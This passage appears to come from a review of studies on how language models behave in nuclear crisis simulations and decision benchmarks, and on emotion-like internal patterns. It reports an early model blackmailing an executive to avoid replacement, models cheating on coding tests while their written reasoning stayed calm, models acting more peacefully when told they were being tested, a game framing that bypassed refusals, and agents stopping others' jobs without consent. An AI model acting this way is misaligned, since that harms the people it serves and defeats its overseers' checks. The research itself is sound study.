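A lack of fear cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. GPT-5.2 stayed below the tactical threshold in five of its six open-ended games, and Claude never chose strategic nuclear war, so something other than fear must have restrained them.

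The models may also have learned from what people have written about war. Payne notes that many Cold War strategists treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than how they calm down, which could make escalation seem normal to a model. Neither study tested these ideas.

Payne hypothesizes that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a preference for peaceful answers, but that this preference works as a threshold rather than an absolute limit. Ordinary pressure did not overcome it, but the prospect of certain defeat did. Even then, GPT-5.2 seemed to keep some restraint, since it tried to avoid hitting cities and never chose the top rung of the escalation ladder.

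Payne has no access to OpenAI's training methods and accepts that other explanations are possible. Anthropic and Google also train their models on human preferences, yet Claude and Gemini crossed the tactical threshold in most of their games. If training explains the difference, the cause must be some detail of how each company trains its models. GPT-5.2 may also have stopped below the top rung because limited strikes seemed enough to avoid defeat, and attacking cities would have risked a similar attack in return.

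If the hypothesis is right, a model that doesn't attack in a mild test could still do so under greater pressure, and further training could raise or lower the level of pressure at which it attacks. All three companies have released newer models since the tournament, and GPT-5.2's threshold may not apply to them.

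## How far the escalation comes from the test itself

Nearly every game in Payne's tournament turned nuclear, but the rules rewarded escalation. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a game with fewer instructions and saw much less escalation.

League and Dawson's AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a crisis over an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

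League and Dawson suspect the goal caused the difference, but they ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to identify the cause. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in allowing free-form moves, and they do not know which difference mattered.

Even a few runs can rule out some rates of nuclear use, though. If they played the first two versions three times each, they had six games in a row without it. That would be practically impossible if the true rate were 95%, as in Payne's games, but would happen about 12% of the time if the rate were 30%. Nuclear use was almost certainly less likely in their first two versions than in Payne's games, but perhaps not as unlikely as their results suggest.

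### Training text and competitive goals

Panda and Reddie think the models escalate because of their training text. The classic works of nuclear strategy explain how to threaten an opponent and show resolve. Far fewer writers have explained how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence requires them to sound willing to use their weapons. Officials often question these threats in private, but their doubts rarely appear in the text that models learn from. A model could therefore learn to overestimate how ready leaders are to use nuclear weapons.

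Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation but have not tested it. League and Dawson saw behavior consistent with it in another set of games about the Napoleonic Wars. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, as if the model were reproducing the historical record.

Training text alone does not explain why Red and Blue found a way out in two versions but not in the third. The two explanations are still compatible, because an instruction to win could lead a model to draw on the coercive strategies it has read about, while a vaguer instruction might not.

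Some games offer few alternatives to attack. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, had fifteen models play 54 matches on a small board, where they could destroy the enemy's base with tanks or a nuclear weapon. The instructions listed these as the two ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. About 85% of the matches ended in a nuclear victory, and one ended in peace.

A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat nothing. Two evenly matched players who fight until one wins therefore average 1.5 points each, while peace gives each only 1. Launches were also secret until they landed, so the victim usually had no chance to respond. Ricci concludes that the pattern of one side launching alone comes largely from these rules and is not a failure of deterrence.

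### Asking about one decision at a time

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues built at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, has no score and no opponent that responds. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's place and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

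In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses from five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that were a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The choices depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. This may reflect bias, real differences in policy, or both. For example, Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and some models cited that promise when advising China.

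Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. One version described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

A model's record on escalation also did not reliably predict its other advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58% of its answers, more often than any other model, but refused to cooperate in 69% of its answers on arms control. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

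The benchmark also offers some evidence about whether menus cause escalation. The researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In those answers, they usually combined listed options or attached conditions to one. In 28 of the 40, at least one of two expert coders matched the proposal to the model's usual answer to the original prompt. Of the other twelve, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. The original menu probably left out some compromises the models would have chosen, but it does not seem to have turned many peaceful answers into nuclear ones.

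Free-form moves can distort a game in another way, because a person or a model has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns of "escalation-through-adjudication", in which the model that judges the moves makes the conflict worse. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, a language model described the state of the world after each day's actions, and the eight countries responded to that description, so some of the escalation could have come from the description itself.

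### Different answers to the same question

A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the benchmark's escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

This inconsistency can cause miscalculation even if the model has no bias. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a nuclear threat in 40% of runs and a conventional one in the rest. A president who asks once could be advised to make a nuclear threat, with no sign that the model usually recommends a conventional one. An official who already favours a nuclear threat could ask five times and have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer recommending it to show the president.

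A rival government can be misled too, because it tries to infer a state's intentions from its actions. If the state's AI delegate makes a threat that it would not have made on another run, the rival will probably look for a motive, just as the models in Payne's tournament treated accidents as deliberate. That could start the kind of spiral Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe.

If a government ran the model many times and took the most common answer, any bias would remain, as League and Dawson point out. On the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often. Some variation may be harmless, because two options can be about equally good. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether experts would be more consistent.

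Models are also inconsistent when they write their own recommendations. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five older models for advice on a crisis near Taiwan. They scored the difference in meaning between pairs of answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate test of the measure, replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average, and changing a text's meaning scored 0.37. They counted 0.25 or more as a real difference, and all five models exceeded that when given the same prompt repeatedly. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops, while the second recommended spending $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defence systems.

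Shrivastava and colleagues then turned off the random element in the models' choice of words and rewrote the briefing in twenty ways that kept its meaning. The answers varied less than before, but still more than if the models had only rephrased the same advice. Two staff officers who describe the same crisis accurately but in different words could therefore get different recommendations.

### Reasoning in Japanese

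The language of a model's reasoning can matter even more than the wording of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise Alpha, an imaginary country competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and Beta could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected the adviser to "WIN", and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds of the game and asked each model only for Alpha's final move.

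When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was winning easily and had no need to attack, the rates were 40% and 0%. When Alpha was losing badly, the rates were 97% and 90%, so the language made little difference.

Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. With Alpha winning easily and the prompt in English, Claude launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction had nothing to do with war.

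Claude's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike or the millions who would die. Claude may have learned this from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which would support Panda and Reddie's view that training text matters, but Touchent could not inspect the training data. Switching from English to another language does not always make a model more cautious. When Alpha was winning easily, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese.

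Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. GPT-5.2 did so in at least 93% of runs, and one of its explanations mentioned that the game had no penalty for launching. Touchent had presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The board game made it possible to compare all nine models, but it also bypassed a safeguard that some of them would have applied to a direct question.

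### When a model knows it is being tested

Tests can also make models look too peaceful. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked twenty recent models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values, it fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

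The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. Without the extra sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With the sentence, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12, mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. The models did not clearly give more weight to civilians. Chupilkin does not treat the change as evidence of deception, but a government that relied on an openly labelled safety test could still underestimate how likely a model would be to recommend war.

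### Instructions that reduce escalation

If wording has so much influence, users may be able to make a model more careful by changing its instructions. Elbaum and Panter tried this with a version of Rivera and colleagues' game in which copies of Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, played all the countries. They ran the game ten times under each set of instructions.

Each copy had to write down its private thoughts before choosing its actions. Instructing it to think about ways to de-escalate lowered the average escalation score by 57%, and instructing it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. The instructions seem to have influenced the model more than the information did.

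Elbaum and Panter also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 1 to almost zero. This cut the average score by 48%, perhaps because the model's more violent choices were also its less likely ones.

Nuclear actions disappeared when the model was instructed to consider de-escalation. However, there had been only about six across all ten original simulations, so one or two unusually violent simulations could account for much of the difference. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less than before. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak support for such a broad conclusion.

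Similar instructions have worked on larger models in a dispute without a nuclear focus. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had eight models play out American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its usual level.

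These instructions may not improve a model's judgement of its opponent. A model told to think about de-escalation may just become more willing to give way, which is safer against some rivals than others. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their other objectives. An official who wanted support for an attack could also write instructions that push the model toward escalation.

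### Comparing the designs

| Study | Goal given | Moves | Opponent | Nuclear option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | National objectives | 27 listed actions | Copies of the same model | Yes | All models escalated; nuclear use ranged from none to frequent |
| Elbaum and Panter | National objectives, plus an instruction to consider de-escalation | 27 listed actions | Copies of the same model | Yes | Escalation score 57% lower; no nuclear actions |
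| Payne | Gain territory | 30 listed actions | Another model or a copy | Yes | Tactical threshold crossed in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, versions 1 and 2 | Players set their own | Free-form | Another AI player | Yes | No war |
| League and Dawson, version 3 | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Free-form | Another AI player | Yes | Nuclear use |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a named state | Five options | None that responds | Yes | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers; threats in 8% to 22% |
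| Touchent | Win | Scale from 0 to 10 | Scripted, cannot retaliate | Yes | Launches in 0% to 100% of runs |
| Ricci | Destroy the enemy's base | Structured actions | Another model | Yes | Nuclear victory in about 85% of matches |

Nuclear use was most common where the instructions or rules rewarded winning, and rare where they did not. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the goal was the cause, but three of them tested GPT-5.2, which makes their results easier to compare. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on the benchmark, crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs.

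Part of the gap between the first two figures arises because one is a share of answers and the other a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would give about a 28% chance over a game, which is still less than half of 64%. The design of the test therefore greatly affects how dangerous a model looks.

The models also differ. In English, when Alpha and Beta were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did, although both had the same goal, rules and opponent. A single rate of nuclear use for "AI" is therefore close to meaningless without the model and instructions that produced it.

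Nuclear use may not require a goal of winning at any cost either. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes simulations of future wars involving the United States, China and Russia in which a model had to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use still occurred, mostly when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay gives no figures. He says exercises with human players led him to the same conclusion, but he had also given the model insights from wargames, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

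If League and Dawson are right about goals, the finding is not especially reassuring, because a government would give an AI delegate goals too. In a crisis, many governments want roughly to settle the dispute on their own terms. Also asking the AI to avoid escalation might not be enough, since a similar request did not restrain GPT-3.5 in Lamparth and colleagues' game.

League and Dawson propose running one fixed model through a single scenario a few hundred times, with and without an assigned goal, and with both listed and free-form moves. That would separate the two explanations they could not tell apart. The experiment would be even more useful if it also varied how much weight the goal gives to the harms of war, since a government can choose what it tells a delegate to value.

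## Whether language models carry human emotion and bias

A language model learns from text written by people with emotions, though it has no pulse or hormones itself. An angry ambassador writes a different cable from a calm one, so a model that predicts text well needs some way of representing which emotion is involved. Such representations bear on the argument for handing crisis decisions to machines, which assumes that machines have no emotions to get in the way. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked for these representations inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested whether they affect what it does.

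### Finding "desperation" and turning it up

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". In each story, a character feels the given emotion. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They called each result an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity typical of one emotion.

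The vectors respond to the meaning of a text as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

To test whether a vector affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. This technique, called steering, leaves the prompt unchanged. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

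An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that steering with "desperate" raised this rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering moved the rate as high as 72% and as low as 0%.

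The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. As before, steering with "desperate" made the bad behavior more common and steering with "calm" made it less common, with cheating rates between about 5% and 70%.

Other emotions had less simple effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail. Blight argued that fear held Kennedy and Khrushchev back in 1962, and something like nervousness seems to have had a similar effect on the model. Removing every pattern that resembles an emotion could therefore make a model more dangerous.

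A reader of the model's output might not notice any of this. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But when they strengthened "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. An AI crisis adviser's even tone is therefore poor evidence that nothing like desperation is affecting its advice.

These experiments show effects on behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that Claude feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that it has emotions even in a functional sense. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivations. Goldenberg and Gross see no such changes in Claude and think the vectors represent concepts of emotions.

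A government would have reason to worry about a pattern that makes blackmail more likely, whatever the pattern is called. But the objection does affect which human failings to expect from a model. Anthropic's experiments do not show that the "desperate" vector narrows a model's thinking the way severe stress narrows a leader's. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting mood in the model. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including other characters' emotions, although the model can look back at earlier text.

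### Emotion in games and gambles

Researchers who steered smaller models in strategic games got weaker and less consistent results. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, used seven kinds of game, with scenarios drawn from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and ordinary jobs. In the ultimatum game, where a player can reject an unfair split and leave both sides with nothing, emotions moved several models in the direction research on people would predict. In the game closest to an escalating crisis, an auction where bidders keep raising their bids to avoid accepting a loss, several models barely moved in the predicted direction or moved the opposite way.

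Steering with a random pattern changed the models' choices about as much as steering with an emotion. In one small Llama model, both shifted choices by about 35% of the possible range. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from the emotion itself. This explanation is less likely for Anthropic's results, because "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had language models play the card game that Bechara and Damasio had given to patients with brain damage. They first had each model imagine a scene meant to evoke an emotion. On average, emotion had no significant effect on how well the models played. Anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made GPT-oss-20b settle later in the same set-up.

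The way researchers induce an emotion also matters. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. Without an induced emotion, it almost always picked the option worth more on average. When the prompt told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt told it to feel angry, it gambled even at bad odds. Steering had smaller effects in the same directions, and the model's choices still depended on the payoffs.

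Early experiments on people found the same contrast between fear and anger, but it was milder. Tak and colleagues suggest that a model told to be afraid infers how a frightened person ought to behave and then acts that way. An AI delegate told to sound furious might therefore take more risks than a furious person would. Other models may hardly respond, since describing imaginary officials as pacifists or sociopaths made no significant difference in Lamparth and colleagues' game set near Taiwan.

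Emotional language from the user usually has little effect on a language model's accuracy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short emotional sentence before test questions. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 95.0% without the sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with it, depending on the emotion. Scores varied more on questions about people's intentions and social situations, which are closer to the judgements a crisis requires.

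Small effects could also add up. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that emotional biases accumulate when an agent makes a chain of decisions. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) describes a trade-off between the chance of agreement and bargaining power when negotiating agents are assigned emotions, though the size of the effects varies between models. Bargaining theory describes a similar trade-off for a state that makes a tough demand.

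### Which human biases remain?

Whether a model shows a human bias depends on the bias, the model and the question. Framing is one example. A programme that saves 200 of 600 people for certain is the same as one in which 400 die for certain, but people are more willing to gamble when they hear the second description.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models that answered without reasoning first. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the wording described gains, but only 38% of the time when it described losses. Across the six models, this gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. In a rough comparison, the gap was 19 points for students who had read little or nothing beyond the scenario.

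Giving the models more information about the options shrank GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew slightly, from 60 to 66. Most of the extra information counted against the gamble, so GPT-4.1 may have improved partly because it had better reasons to play safe. In a crisis, an official could push such a model towards a gamble just by describing a compromise as a loss of territory.

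Reasoning models seem less vulnerable to framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that framing moved all seven of its models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in the opposite direction from people. Extra reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the six biases studied. Kraishan's study and Chandramouli and Gernand's both tested Qwen3 models but got opposite results, so the choice of questions probably matters.

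| Bias | Usual human pattern | Result in models |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | More gambling when the wording describes losses | Strong in models that answer directly; absent or reversed in reasoning models |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | Little in Qwen3-4B; leaned the other way in Kraishan's seven models |
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it | Present in all seven of Kraishan's models |
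| Escalation of commitment | Persisting with a failing plan | Leaned the other way, but not reliably |
| Endowment effect | Demanding more to sell something than one would pay for it | Reversed in Qwen3-4B |
| Ambiguity aversion | Preferring known odds to unknown ones | Very strong in Qwen3-4B |

Kraishan used only five scenarios for each bias, so the evidence for most of the reversals is weak. A reversed bias is still a bias, because the irrelevant feature affects the answer. A test that records only choices can also miss a bias. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a model called Jev that chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs of one scenario, even though the wording changed the probability it gave the risky option by about 11 points.

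Anchoring could easily matter in a crisis. If an AI adviser had read McNamara's low figure for Soviet personnel in Cuba before making its own estimate, that estimate might have been too close to his. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring slightly in all five of Kraishan's scenarios, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

None of these studies tested overconfidence, the bias that evidence from wargames and staff colleges links most directly to crisis decisions. Researchers could test for it by having a model judge the same statements as Friedman's officials and comparing the model's results with theirs.

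### How training passes on human patterns

Language models can pick up human patterns from the text they first learn to predict and from later training on people's ratings. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's emotion vectors came mainly from the first stage. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training strengthened "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated".

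Later training can remove biases or add them. Kraishan cites Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, and Itzhak and colleagues, who found that training models to follow instructions introduced new biases. Tak and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B asks too low a price when selling because its developers trained it to be helpful, which leads it to name a fair price instead of a profitable one.

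Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematics is a key reason why reasoning models resist framing. Developers can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but nobody can check whether standing firm against a particular rival was right. Mathematical training may therefore help a model compare gambles with known odds without improving its judgment of a rival's resolve.

A language model can learn whatever attitudes people write about at length. Governments and historians write constantly about credibility, humiliation and the danger of looking weak, so a model can easily learn from them that a concession is shameful. But it doesn't have the racing heart or lack of sleep that a human leader may have in a crisis, and it has no family or life of its own to lose in a nuclear war.

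The two overlap, because people also write about fear and survival. With "calm" weakened, Claude justified its choice in the email scenario with the words "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH", as if losing the job would kill it. In a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude detected that it was using up its allowance of text. A model can apparently learn how people behave when their time is running out, even though it has no body.

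### Human errors, missing restraint or better training

The evidence that models reproduce human errors is strongest for anchoring and, in models that answer without reasoning first, for framing. The models in Payne's tournament also mistook accidents for deliberate acts, as people often do. But reasoning models show little sign of the loss aversion that Kahneman and Renshon blame for some hawkish choices. A government that checked these models only for familiar human biases would miss biases that run in the opposite direction.

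The main evidence that models lack human restraint is that they showed little horror in the nuclear games. Anthropic's results suggest that a model can learn something that works as a restraint, since weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common. These experiments did not measure whether that pattern is active, or strong enough to matter, when a model considers a nuclear strike.

The same method could help explain why deadlines led to escalation in Payne's tournament. Researchers with access to a model's activations could weaken "desperate" during the last few turns. If the model still escalated, that would favour the explanation that it was calculating its chances of avoiding defeat.

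Developers may be able to remove a model's errors while keeping its restraint. In tests, the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail, unlike the early version, so such behaviour can change a great deal during development. Anthropic suggests adding more examples of composure under pressure to the training text and watching for spikes in the "desperate" pattern while a model works. It warns against just training a model not to express emotion, because that could leave the pattern in place and teach the model to hide it.

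Better reasoning may also make models easier to sway with emotion. Lin and colleagues found that 18 of 23 small models changed their choices in games more under emotional steering when they reasoned step by step. Flagging suspect reasoning and asking the model to reconsider reduced the effect slightly. Training that protects an AI adviser from a misleading description of a loss could therefore make it easier to sway with an angry briefing.

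## New errors that AI delegates could introduce

An AI delegate could also fail in ways unrelated to human emotion or bias, as warning systems have for decades. On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not on board. Officers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, checked with the satellite and radar crews, who had detected no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer, which fed all four screens, so they all showed the same false attack.

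On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch and then four more, and Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alert. He later gave several reasons for doubting it. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not detected anything. He had what he called a funny feeling in his gut, and he told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds that the alert was real at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

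### How much an alert proves

Suppose the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. Over a million such moments, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,100 alerts would be real, so a single alert would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

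A second system that works independently would confirm 98 of the 99 real alerts but only about one of the 1,000 false ones. Alerts from both systems would therefore mean about a 99% chance of attack. If the second system makes the same mistakes as the first, its alert provides no further evidence of an attack.

| Alerts | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One | 9% |
| Two, from independent systems | 99% |
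| Two, where the second system repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
| Two, where the second system copies the first | 9% |

The same calculation can include Petrov's remark about the five missiles. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms would look that small, the chance of attack falls from 9% to about 0.1%. A machine could also do this calculation if someone had specified what a real attack would look like.

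The probability that an alert is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis, that likelihood might be 1%, and a single alert would raise it to about 91%. An unbiased AI delegate could reach that figure, recommend retaliation and be wrong. The same faulty computer is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis than at other times.

### Delegates that share a mistake

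AI advisers may make the same mistakes if they are built on the same model, or if different developers trained them on much the same data. Their agreement could then be as uninformative as that of the four screens in 1979. The third row of the table shows that even a modest overlap in mistakes removes much of the benefit of a second opinion.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents given the same record of an earlier success all chose the same option in all 24 runs of one test. The agents were dividing up jobs, so their agreement wasted capacity.

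Rival governments' AI systems could also appear to confirm each other's mistakes. Suppose government A's system raises a false alarm and A puts its forces on alert. Government B's system detects this, and B does the same. A's system then reports that B is preparing for war, which looks like independent evidence for the original alarm but is a consequence of it. People can make this mistake too, but two fast systems could repeat the cycle several times before anyone asked how it had started.

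### Less time for second thoughts

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that researchers worry about risks including the speed of AI-enabled warfare, miscalculation by machines, accidents, and escalation that bypasses human "firebreaks". Firebreaks are points at which a person has to decide before the violence can go further.

If each minute of checking has a 30% chance of exposing a false alarm, six minutes would expose 88% of false alarms, while one minute would expose only 30%. A delegate can do many of the checks faster than a person, but it cannot make new evidence arrive sooner. In 1983, ground radar could confirm an attack only once the missiles had risen above the horizon, so a faster computer would have had to wait for them, as Petrov did.

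AI could also give leaders more time if it sorted the data in seconds and they used the minutes saved to think. Whether they would depends partly on how much they fear a first strike. Horowitz argues that states confident they could retaliate after an attack are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. This fits the result in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, where players automated their response because they had found a weakness in their command system. States that fear a first strike may therefore speed up their decisions, even though they have the most to gain from slowing down.

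*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may bias leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. Speed alone does not necessarily favour force, since a fast system could also speed up an offer of talks. But speed does make any existing bias in the system harder to correct.

### Moves that are hard to read

When a warship moves closer to an opponent's coast, the opponent tries to work out who ordered it and why. If an AI delegate made the move, there are more possible answers. A leader may have wanted the move, or the delegate may have misread its data or followed an instruction written months earlier for a different situation. The delegate's past behaviour is also a weaker guide than a person's, because a software update can change it overnight.

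This weakens deliberate signals too. Suppose a resolute state would send its ships forward 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, and an opponent initially thinks the two equally likely. If the ships move, the opponent should put the chance of resolve at 80%. But if delegates give the orders, and 30% of the time their choice is no better than a coin toss, the same move should raise the estimate only to 71%. To be as convincing as before, a resolute state would have to do something riskier.

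*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied how AI affects decisions in a crisis. According to a Cato Institute summary, its survey experiments on American national security practitioners found that the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces had a significant effect on their decisions. That is good evidence that practitioners do not treat a machine's actions like a person's, but it does not show whether they judged the rival's intentions less accurately as a result.

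Human moves are also often hard to read. Kennedy's advisers, for example, misread the loss of the U-2 over Cuba. But a state with an AI delegate has a new excuse for a deliberate attack, because it can blame the software. As a result, nobody may believe a government whose delegate really has malfunctioned, much as the models in Payne's tournament took accidents for deliberate moves.

### When each side has its own agent

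Delegates could also produce a bad result overall even when each serves its own side reasonably well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using everyday settings where people compete for something limited. They compared a single agent serving everybody with teams in which each person had a separate agent, across up to five models and 77 scenarios.

In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

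In another setting, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to fit them in. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 93% of cases as a single agent and 57% as separate agents. More communication did not always help. In the runs that Opus 5 completed both with and without a messaging channel, its separate agents succeeded in 70% of cases with the channel and 81% without it, although they could read shared patient notes either way. When Opus 5's agents failed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, one agent still had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases.

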